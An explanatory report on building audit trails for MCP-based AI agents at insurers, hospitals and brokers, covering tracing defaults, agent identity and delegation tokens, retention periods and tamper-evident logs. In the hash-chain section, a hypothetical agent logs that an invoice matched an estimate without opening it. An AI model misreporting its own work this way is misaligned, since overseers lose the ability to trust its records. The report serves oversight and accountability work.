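Developers can find faults from a sample of traces, so FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, advises them to adjust the sampling if their traces are too noisy. But an examiner needs the traces of particular claims. If the insurer keeps one trace in twenty, an examiner who draws 60 claims will find traces for about three. If the insurer also deletes traces after a few weeks, those three will probably be gone before the examiner arrives.

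The other problem is that a trace may omit the content of a call. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, OpenTelemetry's guidance on what software should record about a call to a language model, leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. (A span is the trace entry for one step.) Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. By default, then, the trace for the car claim would include the tool's name but not the claim number or the amount.

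This default makes sense because prompts and outputs are bulky and often contain personal data, and many engineers with access to traces should not see a patient's chart. For production systems with sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference in the trace. They also describe a way to save this content even when sampling discards the trace. Setting this up takes a firm much of the way toward an audit trail, but it is optional.

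The defaults capture the exact name of the model that responded, which the conventions recommend recording and examiners may want. This helps a firm that requests a vendor's model by a general name. The defaults omit the system prompt, so a reviewer could learn which model handled the claim but not that its instructions set a $5,000 limit.

MCP's own software kits follow the same pattern. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, every server built with the official Python kit produces a span for each message it handles. For the car claim, the span would include the method, the protocol version, the request number 17, the tool name `settle_claim`, the start and end times, and whether the call failed, but not the arguments or the user. The kit creates these spans automatically but stores none of them until the developer installs an exporter, the component that sends them somewhere.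 Without one, an insurer could run the server for a year, believing that it traces every call, and have no stored spans.

By contrast, PyPI's *OpenTelemetry mcp instrumentation*, the listing for a separate tracing library, warns that the library records prompts and completions by default. A hospital that installed it without changing the setting could copy chart text into whatever service stores its traces, and would then have to protect that text under HIPAA. When a vendor reports that its product supports OpenTelemetry, the buyer still has to ask which fields the product records. Those fields may also change, because the conventions still have "Development" status and OpenTelemetry has moved the MCP fields to a separate repository.

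### What agents log in practice

The US National Security Agency observes in its May 2026 security review, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that the MCP specification leaves audit requirements to developers. The agency found that many implementations therefore "omit logging entirely or record only minimal operational metadata". It gives no count, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is among banks or hospitals.

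The agency recommends logging every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. With a hash of the claims server's response, the insurer could later show that its stored copy matches what the server returned. The hash doesn't reveal what the response contained, so the insurer has to keep the copy too.

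The NSA also wants logs to capture source information from web headers and to help detect malformed requests, repeated requests and authorization failures. Repeated requests matter to insurers because a dropped connection can lead a client to send the same payment twice. The guidance doesn't bind private firms, and part of it is already out of date, because it calls for a traceable sequence of actions "across sessions" and MCP removed sessions two months later.

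*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) seems to point the other way. It used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers, and found that 90.8% had logging for at least part of their MCP activity. In a manual check of 30 applications, the labels were 96.5% accurate overall.

The two findings are compatible, because Majeed and colleagues measured only whether logging exists. An application counts as having logging if it writes a line when it connects to a server, even if it records nothing about the calls that follow. NextChat, a chat application in the study, logs that it is executing a request and then runs the tool without asking anyone. The sample came from public code on GitHub, where only 1.5% of the applications were built for finance, so it may not resemble the applications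 that banks build themselves.

In 16.4% of the applications in the study, users could neither switch off individual tools nor approve a call before it ran, so logging was the only form of oversight. If such an application's log contains only connection messages, nobody can find out afterward what the agent did.

Developers seem to notice logging problems less than others. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies bugs in MCP programs, with 8 issues under server logging and 63 under calling and running tools. The logging faults include too little output, logs sent to the wrong destination, and log lines that interfere with the server's own messages because both use the same output channel. The count may be low because logging rarely fails, or because a missing log entry breaks nothing until someone needs it and so goes unreported.

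### A proposed minimum record

The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, has published a fuller proposal. It is a paper by two authors and not a standard. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, argue that trace context links records together but cannot replace them. They want each request to produce its own durable record, stamped with the trace identifier, and they list the minimum contents. Applied to the car claim, the record for the payment would look like this:

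| Field | Entry for the claim |
|---|---|
| Caller identities and delegation chain | The claims handler, the claims agent acting for the handler, and the account the server used |
| Server, method and tool | Claims server, `tools/call`, `settle_claim` |
| Input parameters | Claim C-20418, $4,200 |
| Handles created or used, and whether the caller was entitled to them | None |
| Policy decision and its basis | Allowed, under the rule that caps the agent at $5,000 |
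| Data touched, with its version | The claim file, as it stood at the time of the call |
| Result status | Success |
| Trace identifier | The value shared by all six calls |

The policy decision is the most valuable addition because it shows which rule allowed a payment, while an ordinary log shows only that the payment went through. An examiner could use it to check whether the insurer enforced its own limit. Nwodo and Garg also want the gateway, the checkpoint in front of the server, to write a record when it refuses a call. The server never receives a refused call, so its own log would not show a refused attempt to pay $6,000.

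The list has some gaps when compared with the legal rules. It omits the date and time, although the ASTM standard requires both and California's regulation requires dates. The reason may be an assumption that every log entry has a timestamp, but a firm that copied the list literally would leave it out. The list also omits the model version, any human approval and the content of the result, so the payment reference would be missing.

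Redacting sensitive inputs also needs care, because in a hospital the patient's identity is both the most sensitive item in the entry and one that the ASTM standard requires. Nwodo and Garg allow firms to replace a sensitive value with a token that authorized staff can convert back to the original, which works better for a hospital than deleting the value.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a longer list, which asks developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. It also asks them to record the agent's reasoning: how it divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved documents influenced its decisions. Much of this could help an examiner understand why the agent paid, but it would also add a great deal of the text whose legal status is least settled.

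Unlike the MCP specification, the same document assigns responsibility when several agents work together. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, has to keep the audit trail coherent across them. If the insurer's agent passed the damage assessment to a repair network's agent, the insurer would normally be that operator. Its own logs would end at the hand-off, so it would need a contractual right to obtain the repair network's records. A shared trace identifier would help it find the right ones.

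Some of the relevant facts predate the claim. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a tamper-evident account that includes both technical events and governance decisions, such as approvals and waivers. The insurer's trail would show who set the $5,000 limit, when it took effect, and who approved the current model. The systems that processed the payment don't contain these decisions, which are usually recorded in emails or meeting minutes.

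### Reconstructing the $4,200 claim

Suppose the examiner asks about claim C-20418, and the insurer has kept the defaults everywhere. Its host records traces under the OpenTelemetry conventions, and its claims server uses the official Python kit with an exporter installed. Its claims system logs each payment under the login that made it, a service account. Suppose also that the traces happen to have survived.

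| Examiner's question | Host's trace | MCP server's trace | Claims system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the insurer pay, to whom and when? | Time of the `settle_claim` call | Time of the `settle_claim` call | Yes |
| Who asked for the settlement? | No | No | Service account only |
| Which documents did the agent use? | Names of the tools that fetched them | Names of the tools | Current copies, perhaps not the ones the agent read |
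| Which model and instructions did the agent run on? | Model name only | No | No |
| Did a handler approve the payment? | No | No | No |
| Was the amount within the agent's limit? | No | No | Perhaps the current limit |
| Did any attempt fail or repeat? | Yes, without amounts | Yes, without amounts | Completed payments only |
| Why did the agent treat the invoice as matching the estimate? | No | No | No |

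The claims system has the clearest facts, the same ones it would have recorded if a person had made the payment. But they don't reliably link the payment to the tool call that made it. The payment entry has a time, 2:02 p.m., but no trace identifier, and the server's trace shows every `settle_claim` call that day without claim numbers. If three calls ran during that minute, the insurer can't be sure which one paid this claim. The request number doesn't help, because the claims system never received it.

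Matching by time is less reliable when the clocks differ. If the server's clock runs 40 seconds behind the claims system's, the call closest in time may belong to a different claimant. Synchronized clocks, which certified health record software must use, solve this part of the problem cheaply, and an insurer can adopt them even if no rule requires it.

The host's transcript could fill most of the gaps because it holds the whole exchange, including the payment reference that leads to the entry in the claims system. But MCP doesn't require the host to keep a transcript, and a firm may delete transcripts sooner than its claim files. The transcript may also omit a click on an approval button, since the click happens in the host's interface and never reaches the model.

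With a few changes, the insurer could reconstruct the claim without keeping every transcript for years. The server could save the arguments and result of `settle_claim` to durable storage, but skip this for tools that only look up information and don't feed a decision. Every tool in the claims process could require the claim number, so that one search finds all six calls. The claims system could save the trace identifier beside the payment, though that field may be hard to add to a decades-old system. The host could record who approved the call and what the screen showed them.

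The last question in the table would remain. Any reasoning the model wrote out would be only imperfect evidence of how it reached its answer. But the examiner can compare the invoice with the estimate if the insurer kept both as the agent read them. If the two match, the agent's reasons matter much less. If they don't, the insurer has paid a claim it should have questioned, and the examiner will want to know which other claims the agent settled that month with the same model and instructions.

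## Identifying who acted

In the car claim, the insurer's claims system recorded only a service account as having made the payment. An examiner who asks who settled the claim wants attribution, which ties an action to the particular person and program responsible for it.

People often confuse attribution with authentication and authorization, because the same login usually serves all three. Authentication proves an identity, for example by checking a password, and authorization allows an act, for example by confirming that the login may pay claims. A service account can pass both checks without showing who used it. If twelve handlers and two agents all make payments through one account, the claims system can confirm that the account paid and had permission to pay, but nobody can tell from the entry which handler or agent made the payment.

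### Whom the rules want identified

HIPAA's Security Rule has separate requirements for authentication and attribution. A hospital must verify that a person or entity seeking access to electronic protected health information "is the one claimed" (45 CFR 164.312(d)). It must also assign a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity" (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(i)). Health.mil's *Access Controls* (2022), guidance for the US military health system, explains that this identifier lets reviewers trace actions in an audit log to an individual. Unique identification is mandatory for every hospital, but some other access safeguards are "addressable", meaning that a hospital that finds one unreasonable can document why and use an equivalent.

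The access control standard in the same part of HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.312(a)(1), requires systems to admit only "persons or software programs" to which the hospital has granted access rights. The standard has allowed programs to hold access rights since the department wrote it in 2003, probably with billing software in mind.

SEC Rule 17a-3 requires a broker's order memorandum to identify the associated person responsible for the account, if there is one, and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer. An associated person is, roughly, a partner, officer or employee of the firm, or someone it controls. If the order system can't record anyone besides the responsible person, the firm can leave the others out of the memorandum but must be able to give regulators a separate record identifying them. The firm must also mark any order it placed under discretionary authority, meaning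 the firm chose the trade itself.

None of these fields is meant to identify a program. If a broker's agent enters orders under a representative's code, the memorandum looks complete, and a reader will assume that the representative entered them. The rule doesn't prohibit a firm from adding the agent's identifier to the memorandum or to the separate record, and a firm that wants to be able to explain its orders later probably should.

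Under the EU's rules on reporting securities trades (Delegated Regulation 2017/590), if an algorithm made the investment decision, the firm reports the algorithm's identifier in the field where it would otherwise identify the trader. The identifier must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently. This works well for a conventional trading algorithm but less well for a language model, because a vendor can replace the model while the firm's own code stays the same.

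New York's cybersecurity regulation addresses identity through rules on access. Section 500.7 requires a licensed insurer or bank to limit each user's privileges to what the job needs, review them at least once a year and remove those no longer necessary. Section 500.14 requires it to monitor what authorized users do. The regulation defines an authorized user as an "employee, contractor, agent or other person" who takes part in the business, using "agent" in the older sense of someone who acts for the firm. Its definition of privileged accounts includes service accounts with special powers, such as adding or removing other accounts. The regulation therefore covers a powerful service account but has few rules for an ordinary one that several AI agents share.

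The EU comes closest to forbidding shared accounts. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which fills in the details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires financial firms to limit generic and shared user accounts as far as possible and to be able to identify, at all times, which user performed an action.

### Is an agent a user?

HIPAA defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access". Its definition of a person covers human beings and organizations such as corporations and trusts, but not software. HIPAA doesn't define "entity" on its own, so whether an agent is a user is open to argument.

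An AI agent is arguably a "user" under HIPAA's Security Rule, because the access control standard lets a hospital grant access rights to software programs, and whatever holds such rights has authorized access. On this reading, each agent needs its own unique name or number, and a hospital whose agents share one login is breaking the rule.

One can also argue that the agent is only an instrument, like a web browser, which opens charts without having a user number. The standard mentions persons and software programs separately, and Health.mil lists authorized users apart from programs and processes, which suggests that programs aren't users. Health.mil also says that systems should link a user to actions "taken by or on behalf of that user", which fits a clinician's agent rather well. On this reading, the log has to identify the clinician, and the agent doesn't need its own user number.

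Treating the agent as the clinician's instrument works when a clinician asks for a summary. It is harder to defend when the agent starts on its own at 4 a.m. and works through the day's appointments, because no clinician asked for any particular chart. The hospital could be the user, since a corporation counts as a person, but then every entry would carry the same name and the unique number would be pointless. Treating the agent as the user identifies nobody who can answer for the action. HIPAA requires a hospital to discipline staff who break its privacy policies, and a hospital can't do that to software.

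The safest course is for each log entry to identify both the agent and the person it acted for or, for scheduled work, the person in charge of the schedule. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed requiring a unique identifier for each user and each technology asset, a term that includes software. If the proposal became law, whether an agent counts as a "user" would matter much less for logs.

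### Three agents and one login

Suppose the hospital now runs three agents. One summarizes charts before appointments, another suggests billing codes, and the third drafts referral letters. All three reach the record system through the same MCP server, which logs in as `svc-ai-records`. At 10:41 one morning, this account opens the chart of a hospital employee who hasn't been a patient there for two years, and the privacy officer wants to know why.

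The record system's log shows the account, the patient, the time and the action. Its user field is filled in, so an automated check for missing data would find nothing wrong. The MCP server's log shows the client's name, but all three agents run in the same host and send the same name. If the server requires an access token, the token may identify a clinician, but there may be no token if the server runs on the host's own machine and takes its credentials from there.

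The only remaining evidence is the host's transcripts. The officer searches them for the patient's number and, after an afternoon's work, finds that a clinician mistyped it when asking the third agent for a letter. If the host had already deleted the transcripts, the officer could have narrowed the search no further than three programs and everyone who used them that morning. The officer also could not have stopped the responsible agent alone during the investigation, because disabling the account would have stopped all three.

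The hospital could set up the logins differently:

| How the agents log in | What the record system's log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One account for all agents | `svc-ai-records` | Which agent acted, and for whom |
| One account for each agent | The referral agent | The clinician |
| The clinician's own login | The clinician | That software opened the chart |
| A token that identifies both | The clinician and the referral agent | Whether the clinician meant to ask for this chart |

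Letting an agent use a clinician's own login may be worse than giving it a shared account, because the log then attributes the agent's actions to the clinician, while a shared account only leaves it unclear who acted. If the agent opens forty charts in a minute, the log shows the clinician opening them, and the hospital might discipline the clinician over a chart they never saw.

Shared accounts persist for practical reasons. Carleton (2026) explains in *Workload Authorization Grant* that the person who creates an agent usually has no power to issue credentials at the systems it will use, and that agents come and go as teams reorganize. Companies therefore end up with one credential for all their agents and can't tell which agent took an action. Nwodo and Garg add that an agent may need dozens of authorization decisions for one task, and that if each check is slow, teams will go back to one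 broad credential shared by every caller. A written policy against sharing accounts probably won't last if getting a separate identity for an agent takes three weeks.

### How a token can carry a delegation chain

An access token is often a set of signed fields called claims, which are unrelated to insurance claims. The subject claim, `sub`, identifies the party the token is about, such as a clinician.

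RFC 8693, a 2020 Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, describes how a program can exchange one token for another. It defines the actor claim, `act`, which identifies the party acting for the subject. The standard distinguishes impersonation, in which the new token makes the program indistinguishable from the user (as in the third row of the table), from delegation, in which the program keeps its own identity beside the user's.

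Suppose a clinician, Dr. Osei, asks the referral agent for a letter, and the agent sends the medication list to a sub-agent to check.

1. Dr. Osei signs in through the hospital's identity provider, the system that checks staff logins. The host receives a token with Dr. Osei as the subject.
2. The referral agent sends this token to the authorization server, along with a second token that proves its own identity. The authorization server checks whether the agent may act for Dr. Osei and issues a new token that has Dr. Osei as the subject and the referral agent as the actor.
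3. The sub-agent does the same with the new token and its own proof of identity. The authorization server puts the sub-agent in the actor claim and nests the referral agent inside it.
4. The sub-agent presents the resulting token to the MCP server when it asks for the chart.

The main fields of that token would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://chart-tools.hospital.example",
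  "sub": "dr-osei",
  "scope": "chart:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent/medication-check",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent/referral-letters"
    }
  }
}
```

`iss` is the authorization server that issued the token, and `aud` is the MCP server the token is valid for. The most recent actor is outermost, so the chain runs from Dr. Osei to the innermost actor and then outward. Under RFC 8693, a server deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the subject and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information, which an audit trail needs.

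The MCP server still needs another credential to reach the record system. If it uses `svc-ai-records`, the chain ends at the MCP server and the record system's log is as vague as before. The server could instead make a third exchange to get a token for the record system, with the server added to the chain. This only works if the record system accepts such tokens, and an older one that expects a user name and password won't.

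The chain is also only as reliable as the authorization server that signs it. RFC 8693 lets that server issue an impersonation token that doesn't identify the actor, so a firm can't assume that every token exchange preserves the chain.

**The agent's own identity.** Step 2 requires the agent to prove which agent it is. A stored password would work, but someone has to create, protect and replace it. Workload identity avoids this ("workload" is engineers' term for any running program). The platform that runs the program signs a short-lived statement identifying it, and the authorization server accepts the statement because it trusts the platform.

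Carleton proposes a version for platforms that host many agents. The hospital's administrator approves the platform once, and after that the authorization server accepts each new agent the first time it appears, without registering it. In the draft's example, the signed statement lasts five minutes. It carries a display name, which people can change, and a permanent identifier that the platform never gives to another agent. Servers are supposed to log this identifier together with the platform's own, because another platform might use the same agent identifier.

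This would let the hospital tell its agents apart without three weeks of paperwork for each one, but the hospital would have to rely on the platform to distinguish them correctly. The draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf and leaves combining this with the actor claim to later documents. Its attribution section is still a to-do note.

**The user's identity across companies.** The referral agent may also need tools from outside vendors, which don't know Dr. Osei. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how an identity assertion grant handles this. The employee signs in once with the employer's identity provider, and the client keeps the proof of identity. When the client needs a tool, it exchanges that proof for a grant, which the identity provider issues only if the employer's policy allows the employee to use the vendor's server. The client then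 exchanges the grant for an access token at the vendor's authorization server. The vendor uses the subject claim as the stable identifier for the employee.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the grant amounts to a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". That identifies Dr. Osei and the application, but not which of the application's agents made a request. The grant also covers only access to the server, not what the client does there. Model Context Protocol advertises a single audit trail of access decisions across all connected servers. That trail would show that Dr. Osei's client obtained access at 9:00, but only the server's own log would show the chart it opened at 10:41.

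### What MCP can establish today

The core protocol has no field for an agent's identity. The access token can identify the user if the authorization server includes that information, but a client can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no user to identify.

MCP has a way to identify applications. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the preferred method for a client with no prior relationship to the server is to use a web address as its identifier, and the client's developer publishes a short description of the application there. The authorization server should fetch the description, must check that it matches the address, and shows the application's name to the user on the consent screen. This is reasonable evidence of who published the description but weaker evidence of which program is asking, especially for software on the user's own computer, where another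 program can present the same address. Model Context Protocol has warned that users might approve what looks like the real Claude Desktop and give a malicious client access to their account.

Even an application that identifies itself truthfully may contain many agents. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a critique by a vendor that sells products for this problem, says that "Two hundred agents behind one host share one client identity". That description matches the specification, which provides for registering clients but not agents. Enterprise-Managed Authorization is optional and doesn't change this. It had become stable by August 2026, with Okta as the first identity provider and support from Anthropic's Claude products and Visual Studio Code. The servers in the launch announcement came from companies such as Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma, and none was a medical records or core banking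 system.

The client name in the request body is even weaker evidence. In the car claim it was `claims-assistant`, version 3.1, but any program that can reach the server can send the same name and version. Under Model Context Protocol, the field is meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be relied on for security decisions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the official TypeScript kit serves requests without a client name and rejects only malformed ones. The name that a server sends back is no better verified.

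The client name helps an engineer work out which version of an application has a bug, but the caller chooses that name. An insurer should therefore fill the "who" column of its audit trail with the identity from the validated token and, if it keeps the client name, label it as unverified.

### Static keys

Many MCP servers use static keys instead of tokens that identify who is acting. A static key is a long string that someone copies from a service's settings page into a configuration file, and it works until someone revokes it. It identifies at most the account that created it. If a developer at the hospital pastes a personal key into a server that thirty clinicians use, every request appears to come from the developer.

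The best-known measurement comes from the security company Astrix, which examined more than 5,000 open-source MCP servers in 2025 and reported that 88% needed credentials. It found that 53% relied on static keys or similar long-lived secrets, while 8.5% used OAuth, the family of standards on which MCP's own authorization is based. Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials, and public code may be a poor guide to what a bank runs internally. The study also predates the July 2026 version of MCP and didn't measure how many people or agents shared each credential.

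MCP's maintainers agree about the problem but give no figures. Their roadmap, updated on November 16, says that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Standards in progress

The same roadmap makes agent identity one of five priorities for the next six to twelve months. The maintainers want agents to be able to reach servers under their own identity or one delegated by a user. They plan to build on workload identity, identity assertion grants and RFC 8693 token exchange. They also want to finish a specification for proof of possession. Today, anyone who holds an access token can usually use it. With proof of possession, the client also signs each request with a private key that it never sends, so another program can't use a copied token. This would also help attribution, because a server could be more confident that the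 program using a token is the one that obtained it.

These plans are not commitments. The working group on agent identity is still forming, and the review period for the March 2027 release closes in mid-January, so that release seems unlikely to include a complete delegation standard. The maintainers are also discussing a way for a client to show that a person is present, which would help a hospital tell Dr. Osei's request at 10:41 from a scheduled run at 4 a.m.

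Identifying who acted may not require new standards. Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP needs no fundamentally new model of identity management, and that companies should apply established practices consistently across hosts, servers and the systems behind them. The nested actor claim, which has existed since 2020, supports this view, but companies have not agreed on when to use it. If the hospital's MCP server sends a chain of actors that the record system ignores, the log is no better.

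That agreement would most likely come from the IETF. At a June 2026 meeting of its OAuth working group, a participant reported 32 drafts about agents and delegation in the previous six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation (IETF minutes, 2026). Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the number shows interest more than progress.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few drafts with more weight. It sets out a framework that reuses existing standards, and it identifies gaps. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft, meaning the group has agreed to work on the text but has not yet approved it. According to Carleton, one of the two maintainers responsible for agent identity in MCP, the framework treats sharing one credential among agents as bad practice.

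Two other drafts address evidence more directly. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing audit tools often capture isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated what to whom. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, would combine a chain of delegations with evidence that the user consented. The hospital could then check that evidence when a clinician denies having asked for a chart.

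The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for the US government, has made less progress. Its Digital Identity Guidelines, revised in 2025, cover people and don't address how programs authenticate to each other. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents. The paper asked for comments on two questions the hospital's privacy officer would like answered: how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's.

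The hospital can improve its records without waiting for any of these groups. It can give each of the three agents its own service account, so the privacy officer can tell which one acted. If the record system can't accept a token with a delegation chain, the MCP server can log every chart it opens, recording the clinician and agent from the validated token, the patient's number, the time and the service account it used. The privacy officer would then have to match two logs, but both would contain the patient's number, so the search would take minutes.

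## Keeping records intact and producing them on request

The hospital's privacy officer can match two logs in minutes only if both still exist, nobody has altered them and someone can open them. The law imposes four separate duties. Retention means keeping a record for a set period. Integrity means being able to show that nobody has changed the record, or exactly how someone did. Accessibility means that staff can find and read it without long delay, and production means giving an examiner a usable copy. An insurer that encrypts six years of tool calls and then loses the key has retained the records but cannot produce a usable copy.

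### How long firms must keep records

| Sector and rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers: SEC Rule 17a-4 | Daily record of trades, ledgers | 6 years |
| | Order memoranda, business communications | 3 years |
| | Reports that review accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |
| Brokers: FINRA Rule 4511 | Records that FINRA requires without stating a period | 6 years |
| Advisers: SEC Rule 204-2 | Most required records, including communications | 5 years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
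| Banks: Regulation B | Credit applications, information used, notices | 25 months after notice to the applicant, or 12 for most business credit |
| Banks: Regulation E | Evidence of compliance on consumer payments | 2 years |
| Banks: Bank Secrecy Act | Funds transfer records, suspicious activity reports and their support | 5 years |
| Insurers: California | Claim files | The current year and the four before it |
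| Insurers: New York | Claim files | 6 calendar years after closing, or until after the next examination report if that is later |
| New York's cybersecurity rule | Records that reconstruct transactions | 5 years |
| | Audit trails for detecting cyberattacks | 3 years |
| Healthcare: HIPAA | Privacy and security policies, required documentation | 6 years from creation or last use |
| Healthcare: Medicare | Hospital charts | 5 years |
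| | Records of private Medicare Advantage plans | 10 years |
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | 6 months |

Retention periods start at different times. If the insurer closes the $4,200 car claim in December 2026, California's rule requires it to keep the file until the end of 2030, and New York's until at least the end of 2032. A lender's retention period starts when it notifies the applicant, so a log system that counts from the date of each entry would delete the earliest evidence too soon.

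One agent transcript can fall under several of these rules. Applying the longest retention period to the whole transcript is easiest, but European data protection law makes that hard to justify for personal data covered only by a rule with a shorter period.

### HIPAA and raw access logs

HIPAA requires a hospital to keep its written policies and its required records of any "action, activity, or assessment" for six years (45 CFR 164.316). Lawyers and compliance staff disagree about whether this rule covers raw access logs, which show who opened which chart.

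The logs could be included because an access log is the record of activity that the audit controls standard requires. The argument against including them is that the standard does not mention documentation or set a retention period. On that reading, the hospital must keep proof that it reviewed the logs, such as who reviewed them and what they found, but not the millions of log entries themselves.

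The narrower reading fits the text slightly better, because the documentation section mainly concerns the hospital's own compliance work. But the government can seek civil penalties for up to six years after a violation, and patients can ask for a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years, including improper ones. An access log may be the only evidence of an improper disclosure. Access entries are tiny compared with transcripts, so a hospital can keep them for six years at little cost and delete the agent's full transcripts much earlier.

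### Unalterable storage or a history of changes

The SEC has the most detailed integrity rule. Until 2023, brokers that kept records electronically had to use write once, read many (WORM) storage, which nobody can rewrite or erase. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a staff guide, explains that firms can now use either WORM or a system that keeps a complete audit trail of changes. The SEC added the second option so that brokers could keep required records in the systems they already use for business.

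Here "audit trail" means the history of a single record, not an account of a whole task. Suppose a representative writes a note of a client call, and an agent tidying the customer database later deletes a line of the note that looks like a duplicate. With WORM storage, the original note survives and the edited version is a separate record. With the audit-trail option, the system must log the deletion with its date and time, and keep enough information to re-create the original note.

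The history must also include, "if applicable, the identity of the individual" who created, changed or deleted the record. According to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*, a unique identifier can replace the name, so a staff number would do. An agent is not an individual, so "if applicable" could mean that a broker can leave the field empty when software made the change. The individual could also be whoever gave the agent the task.

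Leaving the field empty may comply, but it defeats the purpose if agents make most of the changes. The rule also requires any other information needed to ensure that the record is authentic and reliable, which is a good reason to log the agent's identifier. If an agent works under the representative's login, the history would name the wrong person, as with the clinician's login in the hospital.

A broker that uses WORM storage still has to track who puts records into it. The text of Rule 17a-4 on eCFR requires the broker to have a system of accountability for putting records into storage, and to keep that system's results as long as the records themselves. Whether or not it uses WORM, the broker must automatically verify that its storage process is complete and accurate, and must have a backup or equivalent protection.

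Write-once, read-many (WORM) storage is the safer choice for records that agents write. An agent with write access to an ordinary database can alter its own earlier entries, so the broker must rely on the database's change history to record every alteration. With WORM storage, the agent can only add entries, but its mistakes and any customer data it stored by accident remain until the retention period ends.

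FINRA has enforced the duty to keep records intact separately from the duty to retain them. In 2016 it fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a format that allowed them to be altered.

### Hash chains and signed receipts

Storing a hash of each tool result, as the NSA advises, lets an insurer check results individually, but it would not reveal that someone had removed an entry. A hash chain can reveal a removal because each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

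Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic shows the idea. Each entry's fingerprint is the last four digits of the sum of the payment and seven times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Payment | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 1 to $2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,200 | 4200 | 2400 |
| 2 | $1,150 | 0550 | 7950 |
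| 3 | $980 | 4830 | 6630 |

If the insurer sent the last fingerprint, 4830, to its outside auditor that evening, the altered log will no longer match the auditor's copy. In this simplified example, anyone could work out by hand other payments that produce the same last fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

The insurer needs the auditor's copy because an employee who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, leaving a consistent chain. The employee could also delete the last ten entries. The insurer can detect either change only by comparing the log with a fingerprint that the employee couldn't reach.

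A signed receipt comes from the other party to a call. After paying the claim, the claims server could return a short statement with the claim number, the amount, the time and a hash of the request, signed with a private key that only the server holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the host's log shows a request for $2,400 and the server's log shows $4,200, the receipt shows which request the server processed. MCP doesn't require servers to sign their results, so the insurer and the server's operator would have to arrange this themselves.

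Neither technique proves that an entry was true. If the agent logged that the invoice matched the estimate without opening the invoice, the chain will preserve a false statement. The chain also can't reveal a payment that no system logged. A receipt proves only which key signed it, so a thief with the key can sign too. A valid signature doesn't show that anyone had authority to pay.

A hash chain alone also doesn't meet either option in Rule 17a-4(f), because it can reveal that someone changed a record but can't restore the original. It works best as a check on the storage the firm has chosen.

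Firms must also delete data eventually, and deleting an entry breaks the chain. Firms usually solve this by keeping customer data in a separate store and chaining only the hashes. They should mix a random value into each hash, because otherwise someone could guess a claim number and amount, hash them and see whether the result matches.

### When three companies hold the logs

If the insurer rents its model from a provider and estimates repair costs through a vendor's MCP server, settling claim C-20418 leaves evidence with all three companies.

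| Holder | What its logs may contain | What decides how long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions, invoice text, the model's output | The provider's terms |
| Operator of the estimate server | The call, its inputs and the estimate | The vendor's contract, if it mentions logs |
| Insurer | The transcript, the approval, the payment | The insurer's policy, within the law |

Model providers often keep inputs and outputs only briefly, mainly to detect abuse. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep them for up to 30 days, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. This protects customers' privacy, but it means an examiner can't rely on the provider for a copy a year later.

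A court order can also extend the retention period set by a contract. In May 2025 a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Until the order ended in September, some of OpenAI's customers could not rely on the deletion described in their terms.

A firm also has to know which companies to ask for records. Nwodo and Garg describe an illustrative company with about 50 MCP server endpoints, where the list of connections doesn't show who owns each one or which handle regulated data. They recommend a register of each server's owner, environment and data sensitivity. For recordkeeping, the register should also state what each operator logs, how long it keeps the logs, and how the firm can get a copy.

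Brokers face the strictest rule on outside record holders. Under Rule 17a-4(i), a company that prepares or maintains a broker's required records must file a written undertaking with the SEC, stating that the records belong to the broker and agreeing to let the SEC examine them and to supply copies. Since 2023, cloud providers have been able to file a less demanding version, in which they promise to facilitate the SEC's access and not to impede it. The SEC says a provider may use this version only if the broker can reach the records without the provider's help, including help transferring or decrypting a copy.

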